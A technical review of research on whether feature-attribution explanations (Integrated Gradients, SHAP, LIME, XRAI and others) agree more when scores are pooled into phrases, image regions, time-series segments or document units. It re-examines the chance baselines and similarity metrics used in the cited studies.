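Methods that favour the same types of words can still disagree, because both may favour determiners but pick different ones. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input selected almost the same mix of word types, but under the main selection rule they agreed no more than chance.

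These preferences can also be much stronger with one model than with another. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random sequences of "table", "the" and full stops with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. They measured how far each method's top tokens were from an even spread over the three, on a scale from 0 to 1. From BERT to ModernBERT, the distance rose from 0.02 to 0.16 for Gradient × Input and from 0.04 to 0.30 for the plain gradient.

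### How many tokens to select

Agreement depends heavily on how many tokens each method can select. In the fixed version, every method selects its top four tokens, to match the average number of words annotators highlighted. These four tokens fall in about 3.5 different phrases.

The dynamic version lets the number vary. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, introduced it because a fixed number can exclude a token that scores almost as high as the last one selected, or include weak tokens in a sentence with only one strong cue. Their rule selects a token if its score is higher than those of both neighbours and also above the sentence average. The scores below are invented:

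| Token | the | black | dog | is | running | fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The average score is 4. "Dog" and "running" are peaks above it, so the rule selects both. "Black" scores higher than "running", but the rule skips it because its neighbour "dog" scores higher still. A fixed selection of two would take "dog" and "black", which belong to the same phrase. The dynamic rule tends to cover more phrases because it never selects two adjacent tokens.

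It also selects more tokens, with averages ranging from 4.5 for Partition SHAP to 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. In a list of independent random scores, about one token in three scores higher than both neighbours, and if the scores are symmetrically distributed, seven in eight of those peaks lie above the average. For 24 tokens, that makes about seven, close to the Integrated Gradients figure. The rule therefore narrowed the Integrated Gradients selection no more than it would have narrowed a random list, though this doesn't prove that the method produced noise.

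In the 2023 paper, the dynamic rule raised the token agreement of Gradient × Input by 0.10 over selecting one token, by 0.02 over selecting four, and not at all over selecting more than five. Chance explains at least the gain over four tokens. Unrelated selections of four tokens per method score about 0.54, while the later paper's shuffled baseline for Gradient × Input under the dynamic rule is 0.59, so chance agreement rises by about 0.05, more than the 0.02 the method gained.

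### From 0.61 to 0.69

Both papers use a measure called agreement@k. A token's relevance is the share of methods that selected it, and agreement@k is the average relevance of all tokens that at least one method selected. The calculation is the same for phrases.

For two methods, a unit that both select has a relevance of 1, and a unit that only one selects has a relevance of ½. If the methods select sets S and T,

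agreement = [ |S ∩ T| + ½ × (|S ∪ T| − |S ∩ T|) ] / |S ∪ T| = (1 + J) / 2

where J is the Jaccard overlap, |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|. The scale therefore starts at 0.5 for two methods with nothing in common and ends at 1 for identical selections. Subtracting 0.5 and doubling gives the Jaccard overlap.

With the dynamic selection, agreement averaged over all 15 pairs of methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. These averages correspond to Jaccard overlaps of 0.22 and 0.38. Typical pairs of methods therefore still chose mostly different phrases, although the overlap was much higher than for tokens.

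### Comparing with chance

Kamp and colleagues first used random selections to estimate how much agreement chance alone would produce. Four tokens are about 16% of a sentence pair, and the phrases that contain them are about 23% of its phrases. They shuffled two lists of 100 units, each with 16 selected, a thousand times and got an average agreement of 0.54. With 23 selected, they got 0.57. They concluded that agreeing on tokens and on phrases is similarly difficult, and that observed agreement exceeds chance by more for phrases (0.69 versus 0.57) than for tokens (0.61 versus 0.54).

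The comparison mixes two selection rules. The baselines assume four selected tokens, while the values 0.61 and 0.69 come from the dynamic rule, which selects 5.7 on average. The difference matters more for phrases because the tokens selected by the dynamic rule are more spread out. For Integrated Gradients, the number of selected phrases rises from 3.7 (23% of all phrases) with four tokens to 6.9 (45%) with the dynamic rule.

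The paper also has a better baseline, which the team used to check the dynamic rule. They shuffled each method's token scores within the sentence pair, applied the rule to the shuffled scores, and measured agreement with that method's real selection. The table shows these baselines beside each method's lowest and highest agreement with any other method.

| Method | Tokens selected | Tokens, shuffled | Tokens, real | Phrases, shuffled | Phrases, real |
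|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.64 | 0.64–0.82 |
| LIME | 5.3 | 0.57 | 0.57–0.78 | 0.65 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Plain gradient | 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58–0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Gradient × Input | 6.8 | 0.59 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.3 | 0.60 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.69 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients × Input | 5.7 | 0.58 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66–0.70 |
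| Average | 5.7 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The average shuffled baseline is 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Subtracting these from the scores of 0.61 and 0.69 leaves about 0.03 at both levels. The chance-corrected Jaccard overlap is about 0.08 for tokens and 0.09 for phrases. Kamp and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it uses only their published figures.

The calculation is approximate because the published values have only two decimals, so either difference of 0.03 could be 0.02 or 0.04. The baselines also compare a method with a shuffled copy of itself, whereas the headline figures compare different methods, which select different numbers of tokens. By a rough estimate, this mismatch shifts the chance level by less than 0.005, even for the pair whose token counts differ most.

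Pooling tokens into phrases also gave no gain beyond chance for the pair with the highest agreement, Partition SHAP and LIME. Their agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.82, but the chance level rose from about 0.565 to 0.645, so the corrected Jaccard overlap stayed at 0.49. Integrated Gradients agreed with every other method less than its shuffled baseline did, for both tokens and phrases.

Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input often failed this test, so Kamp and colleagues looked for a stricter selection rule. They recommend using the average of only the positive scores in the threshold, instead of the average of all scores. The methods then select between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens, and all of them at least match their baselines. The paper gives only the lowest and highest agreement per method for this rule. The highest agreement for Integrated Gradients and for Gradient × Input was 0.03 above the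 baseline for tokens and 0.05 above it for phrases. For the other four methods, this margin was 0.02 to 0.04 smaller for phrases than for tokens. Phrases may therefore have helped the two weakest methods a little, but the results show no sign of a general gain.

The gain may be larger with four tokens per method. Switching from the fixed to the dynamic rule changed phrase agreement by 0 to 0.07 for the nine pairs that include Integrated Gradients or Gradient × Input, and by no more than 0.01 for the other six. Average phrase agreement with four tokens must therefore be between about 0.64 and 0.69, which is 0.07 to 0.12 above the random baseline of 0.57. Average token agreement was probably about 0.60, or 0.06 above its baseline. But the phrase baseline is slightly too low because it treats all phrases as equally likely to be selected, when longer ones are more likely to contain a selected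 token. The true advantage of phrases could be close to zero or fairly substantial. Shuffling the token scores, selecting the top four and mapping them to phrases would settle the question.

Chance also affected a later experiment. Kamp, Bakker and Blok trained models to detect causal statements in three-sentence texts and recorded which sentence contained each method's top token. The distributions were similar across training seeds, but Kamp and colleagues said this was partly because there were so few sentences.

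### Agreement with people

Kamp and colleagues report that agreement between the methods and the human annotators stayed constant when moving from tokens to phrases. They suggest that this agreement may already reach its ceiling at the token level, because the methods and the annotators choose tokens from different parts of the sentence. If a method picks "the ships" and an annotator picks "are standing", merging the words into phrases cannot make their choices overlap.

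If raw agreement stayed the same from tokens to phrases, agreement relative to chance probably fell, because chance agreement is higher for phrases. The difference is 0.03 even in the random baselines for four tokens.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. Each pair joined part of the first text with part of the second, such as a phrase in a claim with a phrase in the evidence for it. They averaged the scores of the token pairs inside each phrase pair to get its score. On SNLI (the dataset on which e-SNLI is based) and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, both kinds of pairs were closer than single-token scores to the words people had marked, with the number of tokens held equal.

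Pairs of single tokens also did better, so at least part of the improvement comes from describing how the two texts relate rather than from using larger units. Keeping only the text that phrase pairs selected was more likely to preserve the model's prediction than keeping only the text that single-token scores selected, but removing it was less likely to change the prediction.

### Agreement as a sign of faithfulness

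Kamp and colleagues cautiously treat agreement as indirect evidence of faithfulness, because an answer is more likely to be right if methods that work in different ways all give it. They therefore suspect that Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients were among the less faithful methods in their study. They also warn that some methods may agree only because they are designed similarly. Partition SHAP and LIME, the pair that agreed most, are both perturbation methods.

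The 2025 experiments give mixed support. On the random sequences, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it selected was also the furthest from an even spread, in all six combinations of model and dataset. A method that disagrees with the others may therefore deserve suspicion. But in five of the six combinations that method was the plain gradient, which had agreed relatively well with the others in the 2024 study. How well it agreed changed with the model and the task, so agreeing with the majority in one study is weak evidence that a method is faithful in another. *MCIR* (2026), which compares rankings of feature importance on simulated energy data, is more cautious and reports agreement only as a description, because the methods measure different kinds of importance.

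### When a shared phrase hides a difference

A match between phrases is useful if it doesn't matter which word in the phrase drives the prediction. Kamp and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for natural language inference because, they argue, the task generally doesn't include sentences that differ by a single word but have different labels. They accept that the choice between a noun and its modifier can matter a lot in other tasks.

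Their defence may not hold even for inference. If the first sentence describes a woman in a red coat, changing "a red coat" to "a blue coat" in the second can turn a match into a contradiction. The phrase-level measure counts an explanation that marks "blue" and one that marks "coat" as agreeing fully, although only the first identifies the reason for the contradiction.

The problem is more serious in medicine. In "no fever" and "high fever", the first word may decide the diagnosis. If one method marks "no" and another marks "fever", a doctor would draw different conclusions about whether the model accounted for the negation. An engineer checking whether a model reacts to "fever" regardless of context would also need the token-level result.

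Researchers in this field still compare methods token by token. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* found that five methods agreed more on the top tokens in well-defined disease categories than in a general category where the model often made mistakes. Repeating the comparison with phrases, and with a shuffled baseline at each level, would show whether the methods chose different words for the same finding or different findings.

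## Images: from pixels to regions

The phrases in Kamp and colleagues' study averaged 1.6 tokens, so pooling had few scores to combine in each phrase. But a single object in a photograph can cover 10,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, the usual input size for the image classifier ResNet-18. If explanations disagree because of noise in the fine-grained scores, pooling should have its largest effect on images.

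Two studies found much higher agreement for regions than for pixels, one across attribution methods and the other across trained models. Neither isolates the effect of pooling, so both are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

### High agreement on objects, almost none on pixels

Krishna and colleagues explained the predictions of a pre-trained ResNet-18 on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, an object recognition dataset. They scored single pixels with four gradient methods, and superpixels with LIME and KernelSHAP. Superpixels are usually patches of similar pixels, but here they were the areas in the dataset's segmentation maps, which outline whole objects, such as a person or a dog, and leave the rest as background. Most images therefore have only a few superpixels.

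| Methods compared | Rank correlation, pixels | Rank correlation, superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and KernelSHAP | not tested | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 | not tested |

The other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly on pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement could depend on how finely the image is represented. But the methods differed as well as the units, and nobody pooled the pixel scores, so the comparison can't show what pooling would do.

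LIME and KernelSHAP should agree well on a few superpixels anyway. The team drew 100 altered images per photograph, and five superpixels have only 32 on/off patterns, so sampling error should be small. The remaining disagreement comes mostly from how the two methods weight the patterns in their regressions.

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad measure different things. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, so it shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the pixel's difference from its baseline value, so it shows how much each pixel contributes to the output. The two methods also disagreed strongly on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset of criminal defendants, so fine granularity can't explain that disagreement.

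But the choice of methods explains only part of the low agreement on pixels. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly on the tables but little on pixels, so something about the images, or the network that classifies them, also reduces agreement between the gradient methods.

A pixel correlation of 0.001 is also a poor guide to the correlation between regions. If the errors were independent from pixel to pixel, the Spearman-Brown formula would raise it to 0.91 for regions of 10,000 pixels, about the level that LIME and KernelSHAP reached. If patches of 100 pixels shared the same error, it would rise only to 0.09. If the true correlation were exactly zero, the formula would leave it at zero. Averaging the existing Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scores over the same object outlines would show which case is closest to the truth, without generating new explanations.

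### More features, more disagreement?

Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed more on German Credit, a table with 20 features, than on COMPAS, and more on news sentences than on either table. They suggest that disagreement may worsen as the number of features grows, because more features allow more possible rankings.

Part of this follows from how they measure agreement. Their rank agreement is the fraction of top features that hold the same position in both explanations. For two random rankings of n features, its expected value is 1/n, which is 0.14 for COMPAS and 0.05 for German Credit. The measure would therefore be lower for German Credit than for COMPAS even if the explanations were unrelated in both cases. The datasets and models also differ in many other ways.

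The text results don't fit a simple trend either, because the gradient methods had high rank correlations with each other on news sentences, which average about 44 words. In the version of the paper published in 2024, disagreement on tabular data did not change drastically between 7 and 128 features. The number of features alone is therefore a weak reason to expect merging them to help.

### How XRAI builds regions

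Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, proposed a method that does pool pixel scores. It starts from Integrated Gradients and works as follows:

1. A standard algorithm divides the image into segments of similar colour. XRAI runs it with six different settings, from fine to coarse, so that the result doesn't depend on one particular segmentation. The segments overlap and together cover the image six times.
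2. XRAI drops segments smaller than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels, so that they include the edges of objects.
3. It computes Integrated Gradients for every pixel, once from a black baseline and once from a white one. With a black baseline alone, a black pixel always scores zero, even if it belongs to the black beetle that the model has recognised.
4. It starts with an empty mask and adds the segment with the highest average score, then repeats this until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

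At each step, the gain from adding segment s to mask M is

gain(s) = Σ IGᵢ / (number of pixels in s that are not in M)

where the sum runs over the pixels of s that M does not yet contain. Suppose a dog's face covers 100 pixels with a total score of 50, and a larger segment contains the face plus 100 pixels of grass with a total score of 2. The face has a gain of 0.50 and the larger segment 0.26, so the face goes in first. After that, only the grass is left in the larger segment, and its gain drops to 0.02. The order in which segments enter the mask is the ranking of regions.

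XRAI pools by taking the mean of signed scores. It then picks the segment with the highest mean from many overlapping candidates, which favours small segments that happen to score high.

Kapishnikov and colleagues designed XRAI partly because they found pixel scores unreliable. They demonstrated this with a function of a two-pixel image. The function outputs 1.0 when both pixels have the value 127, and a random number of at most 0.5 everywhere else on a grid of possible values. Both pixels matter equally at the peak, since changing either one sharply lowers the output. Yet in some random versions of the function, Integrated Gradients gave one of them a score of zero, although the two scores added up to 1.0 in every version.

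They argue that retraining can produce the same kind of instability, because different starting weights change how a network behaves far from the image it is explaining. If credit moves only between pixels of the same region, pooling removes the disagreement. The two pixels in the demonstration make up the entire image, so completeness fixes their total. The total for a smaller region, such as a dog's face, can still change because credit can also move from the face to the grass.

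The XRAI paper's tests on real images measure faithfulness, not agreement. The paper blurs each image, restores its pixels in order of importance, and records how quickly the model recovers its original confidence. On ResNet-50, the area under the recovery curve was 0.749 for XRAI, compared with 0.575 for the same kind of Integrated Gradients scores without regions and 0.445 for random pixels. The improvement is large, but the test favors connected regions because it measures restored information by the size of the compressed image file, and scattered pixels compress badly. Restoring regions in random order would show how much of the gain comes from their shape. Grad-CAM, which doesn't pool pixel scores, scored 0.760, about the same as XRAI.

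### Two trainings on chest X-rays

The most direct evidence on whether region-level explanations agree across seeds comes from radiology. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared eight attribution methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, a preprint later published in a radiology journal. They used 10,675 chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax (air around a lung, which can make it collapse) and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia, and kept a tenth of each set for testing.

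For each disease, they trained the image network InceptionV3 twice and DenseNet121 once, always starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. The two InceptionV3 copies performed similarly. Their areas under the ROC curve (a measure of how well a classifier separates sick from healthy patients) were 0.889 and 0.907 for pneumothorax and 0.936 and 0.940 for pneumonia.

The team compared two maps of the same X-ray using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines brightness, contrast and structure. It equals 1 for identical images, and the team treated 0 as no structural similarity.

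| Maps compared | Pneumothorax, two trainings | Pneumothorax, two architectures | Pneumonia, two trainings | Pneumonia, two architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI (highest) | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.836 | 0.754 |
| Lowest of the eight methods | 0.176 | 0.169 | 0.270 | 0.184 |

XRAI scored highest in all four comparisons. Integrated Gradients, which supplies XRAI's pixel scores, scored below 0.5 in all four. Arun and colleagues think that merging small regions into larger ones probably reduces the influence of variation between trained models, though they add that researchers have not studied this property much.

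Each comparison uses only one pair of trained models. Averaging over a thousand or more test images gives a precise value for that pair, but another pair might give a different value. For two smoothed methods on the pneumothorax data, maps from two different architectures were more alike than maps from two trainings of the same architecture, which would be odd if it held generally.

### What shared boundaries and flat maps contribute

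XRAI draws its segments from the image alone, so two models given the same X-ray get the same candidate regions. Their attribution maps can therefore share outlines even if XRAI ranks the regions differently for each model.

SSIM may then reward these maps for being flat. Programs usually compute it in small windows and average the results. In each window,

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)] × [(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

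where μ is a map's mean, σ² its variance, σ₁₂ the covariance between the maps, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants, typically 0.0001 and 0.0009 for maps scaled from 0 to 1. Inside a flat region, the variances and the covariance are zero, so the second factor is exactly 1. The score then depends only on the ratio of the two means.

Suppose one map gives the left half of an image 0.8 and the right half 0.4, and another map reverses them. The maps disagree completely about which half matters more, and their rank correlation is −1, but their SSIM is 0.80 in every window that doesn't touch the line between the halves. Now suppose two maps both average 0.5 everywhere, with independent pixel noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. They don't disagree about any region, but their SSIM is only about 0.04.

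The supplement to Arun and colleagues' paper contains figures that help to separate these effects from real agreement. The team compared maps of different X-rays from the same trained model, using 50 random pairs per method. They also replaced the weights of a trained InceptionV3 with random values, layer by layer, and compared its maps of the same X-rays before and after. The results for XRAI were:

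| XRAI maps compared | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Same X-ray, two trained models | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| Same X-ray, trained and randomised model | 0.814 | 0.723 |
| Different X-rays, one trained model | 0.631 | 0.646 |

For pneumothorax, two trained models' maps of one patient were hardly more alike than one model's maps of two different patients. The difference of 0.012 is about what chance could produce with 50 pairs. The trained model's maps were closer to those of a randomised network, which contains no information about the disease, than to those of another trained network. Most of the similarity in this dataset therefore can't come from what the models learned.

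The comparison with different patients may be too strict, because both maps come from one network and may share its quirks. For example, SmoothGrad's maps of different X-rays from one model had an SSIM of 0.31 in both datasets, compared with 0.18 and 0.27 for its maps of the same X-ray from two trainings. A better chance level would compare one model's map of one patient with the other model's map of another patient. The comparison with the randomised network doesn't have this problem, since it used the same X-rays.

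The pneumonia result is stronger. The XRAI maps from two trained models had an SSIM of 0.836, higher than in either of the other comparisons, so XRAI probably captured something both models had learned. If 0.646 is the chance level, the corrected similarity is 0.54 for two trained models and 0.22 for a trained and a randomised one. These values are rough because SSIM isn't a proportion like top-share overlap.

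The same correction suggests that pooling increased the part of the maps that doesn't depend on training. After correction, Integrated Gradients maps from the trained and randomised models score 0.09 for pneumothorax and 0.02 for pneumonia, while XRAI maps score 0.50 and 0.22. In Zafar and colleagues' text study, summing Integrated Gradients scores also usually raised agreement with an untrained model. Kapishnikov and colleagues argued that XRAI must depend on the trained model if Integrated Gradients does. That may be true, but pooling into regions can still make the dependence much weaker.

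*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018), which introduced this randomisation test, shows that the result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. After randomisation, Integrated Gradients maps still looked remarkably like the originals, but the rank correlation of their signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. XRAI averages signed scores, so if the signs changed in the same way on the X-rays, the region averages should have changed too. The remaining similarity would then come mainly from the shared boundaries and the flat areas between them.

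XRAI maps show more than outlines. Arun and colleagues also measured how well the highest-scoring pixels matched the areas that radiologists had marked, using the area under the precision-recall curve. XRAI scored highest of the eight methods, with 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia, and it did significantly better on trained networks than on randomised ones. But averaging the marked areas of all the other patients, without looking at the X-ray, gave 0.142 and 0.465. Matching the marked area also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. A model might detect a pneumothorax from the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it, and a faithful explanation would then highlight the tube.

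### Why a coarse grid can be unstable

Large units alone don't stabilise a map. Grad-CAM takes its scores from the network's last convolutional layer and enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray. In Arun and colleagues' networks, that layer is a grid of 10 × 10 cells, and they point out that a change in a single activation can therefore alter a large part of the final map. With linear interpolation, one cell affects an area of up to 2 × 2 cells, or 4% of the image.

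Enlarging a Grad-CAM map is different from pooling. A pooled score for 1% of an X-ray averages hundreds of pixel scores, so an error in one of them hardly matters. A Grad-CAM cell has only one score, and enlarging the cell spreads any error in that score over the surrounding area. Grad-CAM maps from two trainings had a similarity below 0.5 for pneumothorax and above 0.5 for pneumonia.

Yet an earlier preprint from the same team, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), found that Grad-CAM, not XRAI, produced the most similar maps across InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. It tested five methods on the pneumonia data and compared maps by Spearman's rank correlation instead of SSIM.

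The change of measure could explain the reversal. If two models rank two large regions in opposite orders, every pixel in those regions changes rank, but SSIM may barely fall, as in the example with the two halves. The models may also have differed, since InceptionV3 had an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 in the earlier study and 0.936 in the later one. Either way, XRAI's lead across architectures is uncertain. Both papers found that XRAI's output changed too little when the network's weights were randomized.

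A cleaner test would average the Integrated Gradients scores from each of two trained models over squares of, say, 4, 16 and 64 pixels, and over image segments of similar sizes. The rank correlation between the two models' scores at each size would show whether agreement rises, without rewarding flat maps. Repeating the calculation with shuffled pixel scores would give the chance level, and using segments from a different patient's X-ray would show whether the boundaries matter. No published study appears to have pooled the same pixel scores at several sizes in this way.

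### Averaging over models instead of pixels

*SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of one image without merging pixels, so each pixel keeps its own score. The resulting maps are sharper. The paper conjectures that this is because gradients fluctuate strongly between nearly identical images and averaging removes these fluctuations. It allows that the sharper maps could have other causes, such as a different effect of noise on different textures.

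Cleaner maps don't necessarily agree better after retraining. In Arun and colleagues' study, SmoothGrad maps from two training runs were less similar than those of any other method on both datasets, including the plain gradient that SmoothGrad smooths. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, but all the copies pass through the same network, so averaging can't remove a pattern peculiar to that network. Averaging may even make the pattern easier to see, which would fit the finding that one model's SmoothGrad maps resembled each other across patients.

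Averaging over separately trained models, which Caraker and colleagues propose, addresses this problem directly without blurring the map. Suppose a pixel's scores have a correlation of 0.05 between two models. Averaging over 25 models raises the correlation to 25 × 0.05/(1 + 24 × 0.05) = 0.57. Pooling 25 neighbouring pixels has the same effect if they share a signal but have independent errors. If they share their errors as well, pooling leaves the correlation at 0.05, while averaging over models still raises it to 0.57.

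Averaging maps across models works only if the models are independent. InceptionV3 copies that start from the same ImageNet weights may share errors from pre-training, and averaging their maps would keep those errors while making the maps look more stable. And if a hospital's model relies on chest tubes but most of the others don't, the average map could hide that reliance from the radiologist, who needs to know about it.

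## Time series, documents and prompts: how units are drawn and corrected for length

XRAI uses the colours in an image to set the edges of its regions. A heart trace or an accelerometer recording has no ready-made words or objects, so researchers have to decide where each unit begins and ends and, if the units differ in length, whether to correct the scores for it. Recent studies of time series, scanned documents and language-model prompts compare such choices. They mostly measure faithfulness or the match with a reference answer rather than agreement between explanations, so they give only indirect evidence on whether pooling increases agreement.

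### Eight ways to cut a time series

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series into segments. SHAP switches each segment on or off as a whole, so it scores the segment directly instead of pooling finer scores. One method makes all segments equally long. The other seven split the series where the signal changes, such as at a shift in its mean or a break in a repeating pattern.

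The series in the five datasets range in length from 150 time points (hand movements) to 4,767 (the brightness of stars). Two datasets have one channel, and the other three have two to eight. The four classifiers are a neural network (ResNet), a random forest, and two methods that extract simple features from the series (MiniRocket and QUANT).

The study measures quality with InterpretTime, which corrupts a growing share of the highest-scoring time points and records the relative fall in the model's confidence. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 counts as 0.5. The two quality measures are the area under the curve of these falls and an F-score, which also tests whether corrupting low-scoring points does little damage. InterpretTime excludes points with zero or negative scores.

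AUC Difference ranks points by absolute score and replaces them in that order, 4% of the series at a time, with values from the average example of a contrasting class. It then starts from that average example and restores the original points in the same order. The result is the area under the restoration curve minus the area under the deletion curve. For example, areas of 0.80 and 0.30 give 0.50. The best possible value is 1.

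Both measures test faithfulness. Papadeas and colleagues did not compare explanations across retrained classifiers or repeated runs of SHAP, so their results contain no direct evidence about agreement.

### Equal segments did about as well as detected ones

The choice of segmentation made little difference for most combinations of dataset and classifier. Papadeas and colleagues chart the scores without listing the values. They recommend segments of equal length because the other methods take more computation and improve the scores only slightly, if at all.

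They explain the result mainly by saying that the other methods often produced similar segments. Their evidence is the entropy of the segment lengths, which is highest when all lengths are equal. But entropy is a crude measure of similarity. With five segments of 10 points and five of 20, entropy under the usual formula is still 98% of its maximum, although many of the boundaries are far from those of an equal division.

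The star data were the exception. Three methods cut them into a mixture of very long and very short segments. With ResNet, and with zeros replacing the segments SHAP switched off, these three did worse than the rest when InterpretTime corrupted the series with random noise but better when it inserted an overall mean, so the best segmentation depended on the type of corruption. AUC Difference showed little difference between most of the methods. Papadeas and colleagues suspect that InterpretTime is reliable only for networks trained with added noise, which they left out because it made their other classifiers less accurate.

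The paper also concludes that the number of segments matters more than the method of drawing them. That is plausible, but none of its reported experiments varies the number while holding the method fixed.

The number of segments should certainly affect how closely reruns agree, as it did for sentences. The study estimates Shapley values by adding segments in random orders. A budget of 3,000 model runs therefore allows about 300 orders of 10 segments, but only 20 orders of 150 single points and less than one complete order of 4,767 points.

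As with words, overlap is erratic when there are few segments, and copying each segment's score back onto its time points doesn't help. If a map of 150 points is divided into 10 equal segments, it contains only 10 different scores, so its top 20% is always two whole segments.

### Dividing a score by its length

Both quality measures rank single time points, so each segment's score has to go back to its points. One option is to copy the segment's score to every point. Papadeas and colleagues propose dividing it among the points instead:

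score of a point = score of its segment / number of points in the segment

The scores below are invented.

| Segment | Points | Shapley value | Copied to each point | Divided among points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |
| B | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| C | 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.60. The copied scores add up to 36, while the divided ones still add up to 0.60, so division preserves completeness. Division also moves B ahead of A.

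In the study, dividing by segment length improved the scores in the vast majority of cases. The gains were largest for the star data and the eye-movement recordings, where segment lengths were most uneven. Equal segments showed almost no change, as expected, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

Part of this gain arises because the tests count how many points they corrupt. With copied scores, a test corrupts all 100 points of A before it reaches B. With divided scores, it corrupts B first and gets a large effect from 10 points. Division therefore suits a test that limits the number of corrupted points, but a doctor who asks which segment contributed most to a diagnosis should still be told A.

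Dividing scores by unit length can also create agreement from length alone. Summing noisy frame scores favours long units, as the variance model showed, but dividing whole-unit scores by length pushes short units to both ends of the ranking. Suppose a series has two segments of 5 points and eight of 50, and every segment's Shapley value is random noise of the same size. After division, the noise is ten times as large in the short segments as in the long ones, so two unrelated explanations choose the same top segment about 25% of the time, compared with 10% without division. Segments of equal length avoid this problem, which is a better reason to use them in a test of agreement than their faithfulness scores.

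### Segments that follow a pattern

In *SHAPEX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue against dividing a time series into equal segments. In a heart trace, the sharp spike of each beat may decide the diagnosis, and equal division can cut the spike in two or join it to unrelated signal. If the whole spike has a Shapley value of 0.8 and its halves contribute equally, each half gets 0.4 and ranks below a segment with 0.5.

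The method learns short characteristic patterns, called shapelets, from the training data. It marks the stretches of a new series that match a shapelet and computes a Shapley value for each. To remove a stretch, it replaces the values with a straight line between the two ends, which avoids a sudden jump in the signal.

This argument is compatible with the results of Papadeas and colleagues. Their seven alternatives to equal-length segments search for statistical changes in the signal, which Huang and colleagues also consider unsuitable because such changes may not matter to the classifier. Equal-length segments could perform as well as the change detectors and still do worse than shapelets.

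Other variants of SHAP differ mainly in the units they score. According to *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026), TimeSHAP scores time steps, WindowSHAP scores windows of consecutive steps, and SequenceSHAP scores longer stretches that are the same for all variables. Kim and Park's own method first groups variables that depend on one another, then cuts each group's timeline where its distribution shifts. One unit might be heart rate and blood pressure together over ten minutes. On artificial data with known answers, the method's overlap with the correct regions was 24.4% higher than that of the best competing method. It also did best in deletion tests on four real datasets. These tests measured accuracy and faithfulness, not whether explanations agree.

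Units of this kind can add a new source of disagreement. Kim and Park estimate the dependence between variables from a random subsample and use random permutations to set the threshold for starting a new segment. Shapelets are found by an optimisation that could give different results from a different starting point. Rankings over different units can't be compared directly, so anyone measuring seed agreement should draw the units once and use them for every model.

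Huang and colleagues say their explanations are more stable across retraining because removing a segment intervenes on the model's input rather than just measuring a correlation. This reasoning is incomplete because two retrained copies of the model may rely on different heartbeats.

### Documents: words and image patches on one scale

A model that reads scanned documents may take in the words, their order, their position on the page and an image of the page. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on such models in *DocXEval*. Gradient methods score every number in a word's vector and every pixel value, while perturbation methods score whole words or image patches. To compare the methods on the same units, the team pools the fine scores within each group and scales the sum:

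pooled score = (size of smallest group / size of this group) × sum of scores in the group

In this setting, a one-token word has 768 numbers, as does an image patch of 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each. The rule leaves the sum for each of these unchanged. A three-token word has 2,304 numbers, so the rule divides its sum by 3. The result is always 768 times the mean score, so it gives the same ranking as averaging.

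The rule affects perturbation scores differently depending on how the program stores them. If every member of a group holds the group's full score, as in Captum, summing the copies and scaling the result gives the effect of removing the word, apart from a constant. If the program instead divides the effect among the members, as in the time series study, the rule divides the effect of a three-token word by 3. With full copies, ablation ranks words by total effect while Integrated Gradients ranks them by average score, so the two methods can disagree about long words even if they agree about the totals.

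Pooling also hid opposing evidence. For one document that the model classified as a budget, Integrated Gradients gave some words strongly positive scores for their text and negative scores for their position on the page. When the team added the two scores for each word, several totals were near zero.

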